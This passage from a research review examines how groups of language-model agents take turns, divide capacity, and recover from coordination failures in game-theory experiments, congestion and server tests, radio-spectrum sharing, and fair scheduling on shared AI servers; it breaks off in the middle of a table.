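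The same researchers found that some models treated announcements as commitments while others treated them as cheap talk. In mixed groups, the resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A message such as "your turn next" could create the same kind of gap if one model kept to it and the other did not.

Experiments with newer models have come close to a direct test. In the study by Affonso, the most capable models played against fixed programs, including three specific to the Battle of the Sexes and four specific to Chicken. The study's description gives an incomplete list of the programs' strategies, which includes always cooperating, copying and choosing at random, but not alternating. There was only one game for each combination, so a single unusual result could mislead.

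### Repairing a missed turn

Even partners who both want to take turns will sometimes miss one, for example because a message arrives late. Suppose that both players in the Battle of the Sexes are Tough in the same round. Some simple rules then bring the turns back and others prevent it:

| Rule that both players follow after the collision | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep to the odd-and-even schedule | Turns resume in the next round |
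| Copy the partner's last move | Both stay Tough and collide in every round |
| Do the opposite of one's own last move | Both are Soft, then both Tough, and they never meet |
| Randomise until the moves differ, then alternate | Turns resume after about two rounds on average |

Copying and switching both maintain a rotation until the first mistake. Two models could therefore alternate for a hundred rounds and still be unable to recover from a single collision. Researchers cannot tell these rules apart if they record only undisturbed play.

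Kang describes two different repair rules. In the Battle of the Sexes, players who take turns continue with the odd-and-even schedule after any history, so a missed turn costs one round and needs no punishment. In the promotions game, a brand can gain by running a promotion out of turn, so the rule is harsher. Both brands start a price war, which costs each of them 2 points per round for two rounds, and then they return to the schedule:

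| Brand due to charge its regular price | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the schedule | −1 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 6 |
| Runs a promotion out of turn | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |

The two paths are the same from round 5 on, so cheating gains 1 point at once but loses 6 overall. Kang calculates that this penalty is enough to deter cheating if the chance of another round is at least 0.16. It also lets the brands recover from an honest mistake, unlike a threat to end the rotation forever. But the published scores measure only whether play matched the scheduled turns in late rounds, not whether the models would carry out the punishment or stop it on time.

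Other experiments suggest that language models may find it difficult to repair coordination after a failure. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), pairs of agents played repeated games in which they had to coordinate. When both agents reasoned about their partner in the same way, each could expect the other to change after a failed round, so neither changed and they failed again. When agents could see more of the history, failures often involved both agents switching back and forth between the same two options. These two patterns are the second and third rules in the table above. Random variation in the models' choices sometimes ended the failures, and agents that adjusted to their partner's way of reasoning coordinated better.

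*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared language models with people in larger groups, where players had limited information about what the others had done. The models overreacted to results, kept switching, and adapted little from one game to the next. If the members of a rotation all changed their behaviour after one collision, they could turn a small mistake into a lasting breakdown.

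A player also has to notice when a partner returns to taking turns. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) replaced one strategy with another midway through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The language models noticed the change but adapted more slowly than people did. In a rotation, a model that adapts slowly might resist an insisting partner for longer, but it might also keep resisting after the partner has returned to taking turns.

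Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After that first defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again unless the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. This suggests that a simple change to the prompt can make models more forgiving. But GPT-4's original behaviour was not purely a failure to forgive, because defecting for the last nine rounds earned it 90 points, compared with 72 for cooperating. In the Battle of the Sexes, refusing to return to taking turns would usually lose both players points, so a model that holds out in one game might not do so in the other.

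No study appears to have let two language models establish a rotation, made one of them miss a single turn, and recorded whether they resumed taking turns.

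## What happens when many language-model agents compete for limited capacity?

Groups of language-model agents have so far matched demand to capacity poorly. In several experiments they overloaded a shared resource or left part of it idle, and did worse than agents tossing coins would have. These experiments are weak evidence about turn-taking because most of them gave the agents no reason to take turns or reported only totals.

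### The El Farol bar and the minority game

The economist W. Brian Arthur based the El Farol problem (1994) on a bar in Santa Fe. In a common version, an evening there is pleasant only if fewer than 60% of the regulars come. Each regular decides separately whether to go, knowing only how many people came in past weeks. A forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because if they all expect a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is full.

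In Arthur's simulations, each person has several simple rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the opposite of last week". Attendance then stays near the limit on average but fluctuates a lot, according to *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026). After a quiet week, more of the rules predict another quiet one, so more people go.

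In 1997, Challet and Zhang turned the problem into the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two sides and everyone on the less popular side wins. According to the summary of later research in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), players with varied strategies keep their numbers close to capacity, while players who reason alike move together, so their numbers swing between too high and too low.

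### How correlated choices cause overloads

If *N* agents share a resource with capacity *C* and each requests it with probability *C*/*N*, average demand equals capacity. Suppose four agents share a server with two slots per minute, so each requests a slot with probability one half. Five of the 16 equally likely combinations of choices have three or more requests, so the server overloads about 31% of the time.

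Now suppose that in some rounds the same history leads all four agents to the same choice, so they all request a slot or all hold back, with equal probability. In the other rounds they choose independently. Each agent still requests a slot half the time, and the correlation between any two agents' choices, ρ (rho), equals the share of rounds of the first kind.

| Correlation ρ | Overload | Exactly two requests | Variance of demand |
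|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 38% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 19% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 4 |

Mori and Johnson show that a correlation of ρ between the choices of *N* agents multiplies the variance of demand by 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ, so the effect grows with group size. With 50 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance 5.9 times as large.

However, correlation can't explain every overload. With two slots, the server overloads only when it receives at least three requests in a round. If demand averages two requests per round, this can happen in at most two thirds of rounds. A higher overload rate means the agents request slots too often on average.

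### Requesting too often

Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds with three or four agents. The agents knew the group's size and the capacity, and saw recent totals and their own past results. They could not communicate. Most had a personality in their prompt, such as an optimist who expects the bar not to be too crowded.

In one set of experiments, three agents with the same personality competed for a single slot:

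| Agents | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend followers | 81% |
| Optimists | 89% |
| Random, requesting with probability 1/3 | 26% |
| Random, tossing a fair coin | 50% |

Three of the four groups, the contrarians, trend followers and optimists, did worse than coin-tossers. Mori and Johnson attribute such failures to agents that reason alike and so request at the same time. But these groups overloaded the slot in more than half of all rounds, which could not have happened if they had averaged one request per round. They must therefore have requested the slot too often.

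The agents' choices also showed little sign of moving together. On a measure that equals 3 when three agents' choices are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated, the language models scored between 2.88 and 2.98, compared with 2.80 for coin-tossers. The measure can miss some similarity, because agents that request the slot nearly every round have little variation to compare. Even so, the main problem was that they requested the slot too often. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar lack of restraint when five agents with an ordinary prompt drew on a shared pool and each kept harvesting.

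Across all the experiments, Mori and Johnson used a statistical method to sort the 154 agents into three groups:

| Group | Share of agents | Rounds in which they requested | Longest time without success, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% | 74 rounds |

The opportunistic agents requested the resource most often, despite the groups' names. Mori and Johnson call the groups tribes, but the agents could not recognise or join one another. The groups partly reflect the personalities in the prompts. About three quarters of the optimists and trend followers were opportunistic, and 58% of the cautious agents were conservative.

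The long waits are evidence against rotation. Three agents taking turns at one slot would never wait more than two rounds. Even agents that each requested at random with probability 1/3 would have a longest wait of only about 20 rounds in a 100-round game. The averages in the table are rough, because an agent in a 30-round game can't wait more than 30 rounds. But three conservative agents never got the resource in 100 rounds, so they didn't benefit from an overload rate that may have looked safe.

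### Fifty drivers and one warning

In other experiments, agents clearly did move together. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone used it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. If each agent had chosen by an independent coin toss, trips would have averaged 60.8 minutes.

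Each agent saw its own road and travel time for the previous five days. Some groups also received a daily message:

| Daily message | Average trip | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly everyone changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes | Swings that became smaller |
| A tip naming the road that had been less crowded | 64 minutes | Close to an even split |
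| The tip, plus a warning that many others might follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on the same road |

Without a message, the agents behaved like the Qwen pairs that switched in phase, but on a larger scale. In one group, an early split of 29 to 21 became 2 to 48 when all 29 agents on the slower road switched roads and only two of the other 21 did. After that, nearly the whole group switched together every day.

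The warning stopped the agents from switching roads but did not relieve the congestion. The agents expected others to take the emptier road, so they avoided it. When 47 agents were on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road could have cut the trip from 95 minutes to 26 by being the only one to switch. The problem persisted when Ezaki and colleagues extended the experiment to 100 rounds.

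Trips were shorter when only some agents received the warning. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents saw yesterday's travel times, trips averaged 71 minutes when nobody received the warning, 65 minutes when 5 agents did, and 95 minutes when all 20 did. The warned agents avoided the less-crowded road while most of the others took it, so the two tendencies partly cancelled out.

People did not need different messages. Twelve groups of 20 people, given either the travel times or the tip and warning, averaged about 62 minutes. Some people consistently took the road that had been less crowded, and others consistently avoided it.

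Ezaki and colleagues then put people and agents in the same groups and gave them all the tip and warning:

| Group of 20 | Agents' average trip | People's average trip | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 67 minutes | 57 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 80 minutes | 44 minutes | 71 minutes |

In the groups with 15 agents, the agents nearly always took the same road, and people learned to take the other one. If all 15 agents use one road and all 5 people use the other, the agents' trips take 80 minutes and the people's take 40, which is close to what happened. The people reduced congestion for the whole group but got most of the benefit themselves.

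How similarly agents act also depends on how a prompt describes the situation. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents moved around a circle after reading where the others were. At the stronger of two levels of influence between agents, GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms, and Claude agents did the reverse.

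### The recovered server

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models' choices are much more alike than people's, even when nothing rewards agreement. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, October 2026) showed how much capacity such similarity can waste. In the experiment, 16 agents each had one job and chose between two servers. One server failed and then recovered, but the shared status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable.

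The agents first had to discover that the failed server had recovered. In a test where no agent had yet succeeded at the recovered server, none of the Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried it after a reminder of the existing rules. When the prompt explained that a failed server could recover and gave a more detailed status report, 99% tried it.

Discovering the recovery did not solve the problem of dividing the jobs. In the main test, nine agents with identical prompts had one last chance to choose. The recovered server could process six jobs and the other server two, so the group could complete at most eight. If *m* agents choose the recovered server and the rest choose the other, the number of completed jobs is:

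min(*m*, 6) + min(9 − *m*, 2)

Seven agents at the recovered server and two at the other would complete all eight jobs. If the agents chose independently, they would do best by each picking the recovered server with probability 0.74, which would complete 7.40 jobs on average.

All the agents then saw a record of a successful job at the recovered server. Nearly every GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agent chose that server, so the groups completed 6.00 to 6.04 jobs and left the other server almost unused. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents mostly chose the smaller server and completed only 4.88 jobs. Each agent at the crowded server had a 6/9 chance of completing its job, but would have been certain to complete it if it alone had gone to the empty server. Telling Luna and Haiku agents that nine of them were still waiting did not remove the crowding.

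Ezaki and colleagues then added a number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Each number appeared equally often in both conditions.

| Average jobs completed | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
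| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

This is the clearest evidence that correlated choices waste capacity. With the same numbers, 160 of 216 Sol agents chose the recovered server, and with different numbers 158 did. Total demand for each server hardly changed, but different numbers spread it more evenly within each group. In a separate test, Sol agents with numbers below 0.7 never chose the smaller server, while two thirds of those with higher numbers did. Luna and Haiku had the same kind of information but used it little or not at all.

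Other groups of agents have done better or recovered from crowding. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), language-model shippers also began by making very similar choices. But prices, capacities and ratings responded to those choices, and whether the shippers kept choosing so similarly depended on how the market worked. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents allocating network resources tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds and did not present the game as zero-sum.

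### Do more capable models do worse?

Mori and Johnson report that larger models coordinate worse than smaller ones. With four agents and two slots, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31% for random requests. The larger models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones were GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. But the experiments also differed in the agents' personalities and in how the program added randomness, so model size may not explain the difference.

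The 72.5% figure for larger models is also hard to reconcile with the three behavioural groups. Mori and Johnson classified 19 of the 20 agents in their four-agent experiments with large models as aggressive. Agents in the aggressive group requested the resource during an overload in 21% of rounds on average. But if three or more of the four agents request it in 72.5% of rounds, the average for each agent must be at least 54%. The aggressive group is too small to average 21% if it includes 19 such agents. If these were the experiments behind the 72.5% figure, one of the two results must be wrong.

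A related study, Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, did not compare weaker models with stronger ones. Its seven agents used six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, which are much older and smaller than the others in this section, with 124 to 410 million parameters. The agents did not know the capacity, which ranged from one to six. In each round:

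1. The model read a list of how many agents had recently requested the resource, and the program recorded the probability it gave to each possible next number.
2. The program added up the probabilities of all the numbers within capacity.
3. An agent that was a pure "follower" requested the resource with that probability. A pure "anti-follower" used the opposite probability, and other agents fell in between.

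Johnson made the groups more sophisticated by mixing different models, letting agents adjust these tendencies based on their results, and having the program group agents with similar tendencies. In the baseline group, each agent requested with probability *C*/*N*. With a capacity of one, the baseline would overload in 26% of rounds, while the most sophisticated group overloaded in 91.5%. With a capacity of five, the baseline would overload in 36% of rounds, while the most sophisticated group almost never did. The most sophisticated group began to outperform the baseline when capacity was about half the number of agents.

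The design largely explains this. When capacity is one, the models rarely predict that demand will stay within it, so the anti-followers, usually about three of them, request almost every time and cause an overload. When capacity is five, the models usually do predict this, so the followers request and the anti-followers hold back, which leaves only three or four requests. The experiment therefore shows when it helps to have two groups that react in opposite ways, but it doesn't show what happens as models become more intelligent.

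Johnson also reports that when capacity was one, followers won 84% of the time. But agents also won by not requesting the resource during an overload. Demand stayed within capacity in only 8.5% of rounds, so about nine in ten of the followers' wins must have come from correctly predicting an overload and holding back, and they rarely got the resource.

The experiments by Ezaki and colleagues used more recent models and showed no consistent effect of capability. On the two roads, GPT-5.4 mini agents with the tip and warning averaged 92 minutes without reasoning and 70 to 75 minutes with it. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Luna groups, which never got stuck on one road without it but got stuck in all ten runs with it, whether or not they received the warning. In the server test, Sol and Opus agents reasoned at length but crowded one server, as Luna and Haiku agents did. Sol agents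 then used the different numbers to spread out, and so did Gemini Flash-Lite agents, which reasoned very little.

These results show that more capable models can still fail to coordinate, but not that they generally do worse. The tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

### Could any of these agents have taken turns?

As in the market-entry experiments with people, agents can match capacity without taking turns. Turn-taking doesn't guarantee a match either, since two groups could go to the bar on alternate weeks and each be too large for it. To tell whether agents take turns, researchers need to know who got access in each round.

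In most of the experiments above, agents could not tell each other apart, but in two other studies they could. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) let agents see what particular other agents had done in an El Farol game. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) gave agents names and let them exchange messages.

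| Study | What the results show about individual access | Could agents identify one another? | Was there a reason to take turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mori and Johnson | Number of successes and longest wait | No | With two slots for four agents, but not with one for three |
| Johnson | Share of rounds won, including by holding back | No | Only with a capacity of four or more, and the models could not see whose turn it was |
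| Ezaki and colleagues, roads | Each driver's average travel time | No | No, because an even split treats everyone alike |
| Ezaki and colleagues, servers | How many jobs met the deadline | No | No, because each agent had one job |
| Ilami and Heydari | Nothing, only the group's total payoff | Yes, by number | Yes |
| Takata and colleagues | How long agents had been in the bar | Yes, by name | Only to avoid discomfort, with no points at stake |

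Agents can sometimes rotate without identifying one another. An agent that requests a slot and sees a total of one knows it was alone, while the others know somebody else had that slot. They could use this information to settle the order one place at a time, as in the earlier example with four agents and four slots.

In Mori and Johnson's experiments with three agents and one slot, the payoffs were a bigger obstacle to rotation. Agents scored +1 for requesting when demand was within capacity or for holding back during an overload, and −1 otherwise. If three agents take turns using the slot, each scores +1 once and −1 twice every three rounds. They score the same if two agents request the slot every round and the three take turns holding back, even though the resource then overloads every round. With four agents and two slots, rotation gives the highest total. Johnson used the same payoffs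 with seven agents, where rotation gives the highest total only if the capacity is at least four.

Some of these experiments also made rotation harder by reversing each agent's choice with probability 0.15. With three agents and one slot, even a perfect rotation would then overload the resource in about 24% of rounds, nearly as often as random requests would.

Ilami and Heydari's game was a better test. In each of 20 rounds, ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B decided whether to go to the bar. Agents that went scored 10 if at most six went and −2 if more did, while those that stayed home scored 1. Each agent always saw its own past choices and the previous round's attendance. The conditions varied how many of the other agents' past choices it also saw, from none to all.

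The payoffs allow a comparison between the agents' results and some simple patterns. As in the study, each round counts 5% less than the one before:

| Pattern | Group's total payoff |
|---|---|
| Six agents go each round, taking turns | 821 |
| Every agent tosses a coin | 510 |
| One agent goes each round, taking turns | 244 |
| Language models that saw no one else's choices | 192 |
| Everyone always stays home | 128 |
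| Language models that saw everyone's choices | 125 |

On average, the agents did much worse than players who choose by coin toss. When they could see everyone's past choices, they did no better than if they had all stayed home. These totals are too low for the agents to have kept up a rotation that used the bar well. But we can't tell from the totals whether the agents tried to take turns, whether a few agents got most of the good evenings, or whether the whole group repeatedly went out on the same evenings and stayed home on the same evenings.

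Giving the agents more information about the others did not help, even though a rotation was easy to describe. The agents were also told in the prompt that going was usually the better choice, which gave them a reason to go too often. Ilami and Heydari used only one small model, and a more capable one might have used the extra information better.

In the experiments by Takata and colleagues, 20 GPT-4o agents moved around a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 or more agents were inside. The agents had names and memories and could send messages to others nearby, so they could have agreed to take turns, but the prompt gave them no task and no points to earn.

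Over ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the limit. Agents inside the bar chose to stay where they were 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. In one run, an agent repeatedly left to make room for the others. But when the bar first became crowded, the agents that stayed had been inside longer than those that left. Under turn-taking, the agents that had been inside longest would have left first.

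## Should turns on spectrum and compute be assigned or left to the agents?

Assigning turns works best where one operator controls the resource and can see who is waiting, as on a server. Where nobody is in charge, as on many radio channels, agents can learn a fair schedule themselves if they see the same signal, follow the same rule and rarely join or leave. Language-model agents have learned to share a radio channel in small simulations, though their prompts contained a lot of help.

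### Round-robin, time slots and back-off

Engineers had standard ways of sharing processors and radio channels long before language models. In round-robin scheduling, a coordinator keeps a list of users and serves each one in turn. In time-division access, each device transmits only in its own slot of a repeating frame. With random back-off, devices that collide each wait a random time before trying again, which makes another collision less likely. Ordinary Wi-Fi devices use back-off and also listen before they transmit.

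| Method | What it needs | What it wastes |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | A coordinator and a list of users | Time spent finding out who is waiting and switching between users |
| Time-division | A shared clock, and an owner for each slot | Slots whose owner has nothing to send |
| Random back-off | A way to notice collisions, and a source of randomness | Collisions and waiting time |

Suppose ten devices share a channel and only some have data to send. The table shows the share of slots that carry data successfully. Under random access, each of the *m* devices with data transmits with probability 1/*m*, which is the best choice if they all use the same probability.

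| Devices with data | Time-division | Random access |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 40% | 42% |
| 5 | 50% | 41% |
| 10 | 100% | 39% |

Fixed slots are therefore better on a busy channel and random access on a quiet one. As the number of devices grows, the share of slots that random access fills falls towards 37%. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) gives the same limit for ALOHA, an early radio protocol. A round-robin coordinator that skips idle devices could fill every slot in all four rows, but it has to know which devices are waiting. On a server the queue shows this, but on a radio channel the devices have to report it, which takes up airtime.

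### Learning a schedule from a shared signal

Cigler and Faltings designed a method that needs no coordinator and avoids most of the waste of back-off. All the agents observe a number that changes from round to round, such as a clock reading or the last digits of a stock price. The number says nothing about who should transmit. Each agent keeps a table with one entry for every value the signal can take, and each entry is either a channel or "stay quiet". The agents then learn as follows:

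1. At the start, each agent fills every entry with a random channel.
2. In each round, the agent looks up the current signal and transmits on the channel in that entry. If the entry is "stay quiet", it listens to a random channel.
3. If the transmission succeeds, the agent keeps the entry.
4. If it collides, the agent changes the entry to "stay quiet" with a fixed probability.
5. If the agent was listening and heard nothing, it writes that channel into the entry.

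Once an agent has a channel to itself for some signal value, it keeps that channel whenever the value comes up, because the other agents detect that the channel is busy.

With three agents, one channel and a back-off probability of one half, all three agents transmit and collide the first time a value comes up. Exactly one then stays in with probability 3/8. If all three drop out, they find the channel free the next time that value comes up, and all come back. On average, the agents waste 2.8 appearances of each value before one of them owns it.

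Cigler and Faltings prove that, for one channel and one signal value, the expected number of rounds needed for learning grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of agents. Doubling the number of agents therefore raises this upper bound by a roughly constant number of rounds. In their simulations with 64 agents, learning time rose roughly in proportion to the number of signal values.

The agents settle each value separately, so one agent can win several values and another none. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index. It divides the square of the agents' total turns by the number of agents times the sum of each agent's squared turns. The index is 1 if all agents have equal shares and 1/*N* if one of *N* agents has everything. With *C* channels and *K* signal values, they derive a value of:

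*CK* / (*CK* + *N* − *C*)

For four agents that share one channel, this gives:

| Signal values | Jain index | Chance that a given agent never gets a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 32% |
| 12 | 0.80 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.93 | 0.001% |

With four values, the chance that each agent wins exactly one is 9%, so the method seldom produces a perfect rotation. More values bring the shares closer together but take longer to learn.

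The signal also determines the order of turns. A clock that counts through the values produces a repeating schedule. A random signal evens out the shares only in the long run, and an agent that owns a quarter of the values would still get no turn in about 6% of ten-round stretches. Either way, the agents reach a correlated equilibrium without a scheduler.

Cigler and Faltings compared their method with two general-purpose learning algorithms. Those also ended without collisions, but with N channels, only N agents ever transmitted. Wang and colleagues (2011) used the transmitted data itself as the signal on real wireless devices and, according to Cigler and Faltings, achieved two to three times the throughput of random access.

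The method works less well when the group changes. In one set of simulations, a quarter of the agents learned a schedule first and the others joined one at a time. On a single channel, when newcomers tried every slot, the last quarter to join ended up with about 4.5 times the throughput of the first quarter. When newcomers tried only as many slots as their fair share, the last quarter got about a fifth as much as the first.

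Restarts do more damage, because an agent that restarts forgets its table. With 32 agents on one channel and 32 signal values, throughput fell to the level of random access when each agent had a 0.1% chance of restarting in any round, or one restart in the group every 31 rounds on average. With 160 signal values, one restart every 312 rounds was enough, because the additional values, which make sharing fairer, also make the schedule slower to repair.

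The agents must also be willing to back off. If transmitting carries no penalty, an agent that never backs off will eventually take every slot. *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate* (2018) adds quotas, monitoring and punishments so that an agent can gain very little by breaking the rule. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) gives learning agents in a simulated fishery an arbitrary periodic signal.

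### Language models on Wi-Fi and radio spectrum

Neighbouring Wi-Fi access points can take turns transmitting, or transmit at the same time if they are far enough apart. *Large Language Models for Wireless Communications* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a language-model agent runs each access point. When interference was high, the agents collided several times at first but settled on a collision-free schedule after a few rounds.

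*Learning Multi-Access Point Coordination in Agentic AI Wi-Fi with Large Language Models* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach in more detail. An access point that has won the channel through ordinary contention leads several rounds of negotiation, each with five transmission slots. Its agent chooses its slots and proposes a plan to the other agents in plain language. They choose their slots, everyone transmits, and the others report their results to the leader. Each agent then scores the round, reflects on it and stores strategies that worked well.

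Fan and colleagues measured throughput as the share of time that carried successful transmissions, added up over all access points. It can exceed 1 when several transmit at once. They compared the agents with a Wi-Fi 6 method whose settings they had optimised for each layout:

| Access points | Wi-Fi 6 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, close together | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Two, far apart | 1.05 | 1.85 | 1.87 |
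| Three, close together | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Three, far apart | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.80 |

The largest gains came from transmitting at the same time rather than taking turns. When two access points were close together, throughput fell from 1.00 to 0.4 without the negotiation, below the 0.5 that two agents would get by tossing a coin for each slot.

Fan and colleagues had put handwritten examples of good practice into the agents' memories, so the agents did not have to invent time-sharing, and those with DeepSeek-R1 shared time from the start. The agents also had no conflict of interest, because their instructions rewarded the throughput of the whole group. A throughput of 1.00 does not show that they shared fairly, because one access point that used all five slots in every round would get the same score. Two access points can't divide five slots evenly, so to share fairly they would have to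 alternate between three slots and two.

Speed is another obstacle. Each round of the simulation allows 400 microseconds for transmission. In *LLM-Driven Large-Scale Spectrum Access* (Yang, Gao and Zhang, 2026), a model with 7 billion parameters took seven to eight seconds per decision, long enough for almost 19,000 such rounds. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend their system for slower planning decisions.

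Their system is fully central. A base station summarises the state of the network in a prompt, a model trained for the task writes code that assigns channels to users, and an ordinary program repairs any conflicts. In the largest tests, they compared it with a classical solver that splits the problem into parts and had the same amount of time:

| Active users | Channels | Language model | Classical solver | Random assignment |
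|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 26,545 | 27,703 | 20,713 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 41,891 | 38,540 | 32,702 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 55,099 | 53,096 | 43,159 |

The numbers are total throughput. The 4% lead in the last row may not mean much, because in two of the smaller tests a simpler learning program scored up to 2% higher than an exhaustive search, which should be impossible if both faced the same conditions. Yang and colleagues tested how well a model can match users to channels. There were five channels for every active user, so nobody had to wait, and the tests don't show whether the model would share a scarce channel fairly over time.

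### Why equal turns on a server are not equal shares

Unlike radio slots, jobs on a server vary in length. Suppose a server alternates between two agents and runs one model call for each. Agent A's calls take 1 second and agent B's take 9. Both get the same number of turns, but A gets only a tenth of the time. If A's task consists of 60 calls, it takes ten minutes instead of the one minute it would take on an otherwise empty server.

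Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, measure this effect as slowdown, the time a task takes on the shared server, including waiting, divided by the time it would take alone. A's slowdown is 10 and B's is 1.1. By this measure, the same delay hurts short jobs more, since a ten-minute wait gives a two-minute job a slowdown of 6 and a 50-minute job only 1.2.

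Slowdown also rises when a server is busy, so Lee and colleagues calculate a normalised version, which divides the processing time an agent was entitled to under equal sharing by the work it completed. In the ten-minute example, each agent was entitled to five minutes. A completed one minute of work, so its normalised slowdown is 5. B completed nine minutes, which gives 0.56. A score of 1 means an agent received its fair share, and a higher score means it received less.

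A server could switch between agents more often to even out their time, but switching can create extra work. The server stores intermediate results for the text the model has already read for each agent. If it removes them to make room for another agent, it has to reload or recompute them later. In one test, Lee and colleagues compared serving requests in order of arrival with keeping each agent's results in memory between calls. Keeping them reduced the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0. But the 99th percentile, which only the worst-off 1% of agents exceed, rose from 6.6 to 10.7 because some agents had to wait much longer for memory.

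Their scheduler, Duru, gives priority to the agent with the highest normalised slowdown. This resembles the order that Kuzmics and colleagues derived for two patient players, in which the better role always goes to whoever is behind. If that agent's request does not fit into memory, Duru serves others first, but it makes an exception to its memory limit once a waiting agent has fallen behind its fair share.

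Lee and colleagues tested Duru in 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware. It reduced the 99th percentile of normalised slowdown by 44% on average, and its throughput ranged from 92% to 127% of an existing scheduler's. Fairness got worse in one combination, where long inputs slowed other agents that were already running. In a simulated replay of 48 hours of coding-assistant traffic, 97.4% of tasks under Duru finished within five times the time they would take running alone, compared with 93.4% under NVIDIA's Dynamo. Duru used an average of 76 processors, while Dynamo used 89.

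Duru bases priorities on observed progress, so agents can't move up by claiming their work is urgent. It also gives each task one share, however many helper agents the task starts. A user could still get more shares by splitting one task into several, so a fair scheduler also has to identify which tasks belong to the same user.

### Capacity that agents can split

Agents don't need turns if they can divide the capacity within a round. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, agents that run on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network. Each pays its bid and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of all bids. For two agents that each value the full capacity at 2, the results are:

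| Agent 1's bid | Agent 2's bid | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.34 |

In the Nash equilibrium, both agents bid 0.5. Both would do better if they each bid 0.1, but then either could gain by raising its bid. The network is fully used in every row, so these agents can lose money but can't waste capacity the way colliding agents do.

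When the prompt told the agents to maximise their immediate payoff, they went to the equilibrium. When another prompt explained that lowering their bids together would benefit everyone, and advised them to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones, they did lower their bids together. Cooperation after such detailed advice is weak evidence that they would cooperate unprompted. In larger groups, agents cooperated if they could see each other's bids but behaved erratically if they saw only the total, although the total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs.

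Rotation would not improve on low bids here. If the two agents alternated, with one bidding almost nothing while the other stayed out, each would earn nearly 2 in one round and 0 in the next. They would average nearly 1, the same as if both bid almost nothing every round. Rotation is better than splitting the capacity when half of it is worth less than half the value of the whole, for example when a job needs all of a processor's memory to run. Splitting is better when the first part of the capacity is the most valuable.

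### A coordinator or a shared rule?

The strongest evidence for central assignment comes from Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*. In one of their tests, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI use that was too small for all their jobs. Either one coordinator agent handled all the requests, or each researcher had a separate agent. The scores are the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible:

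| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
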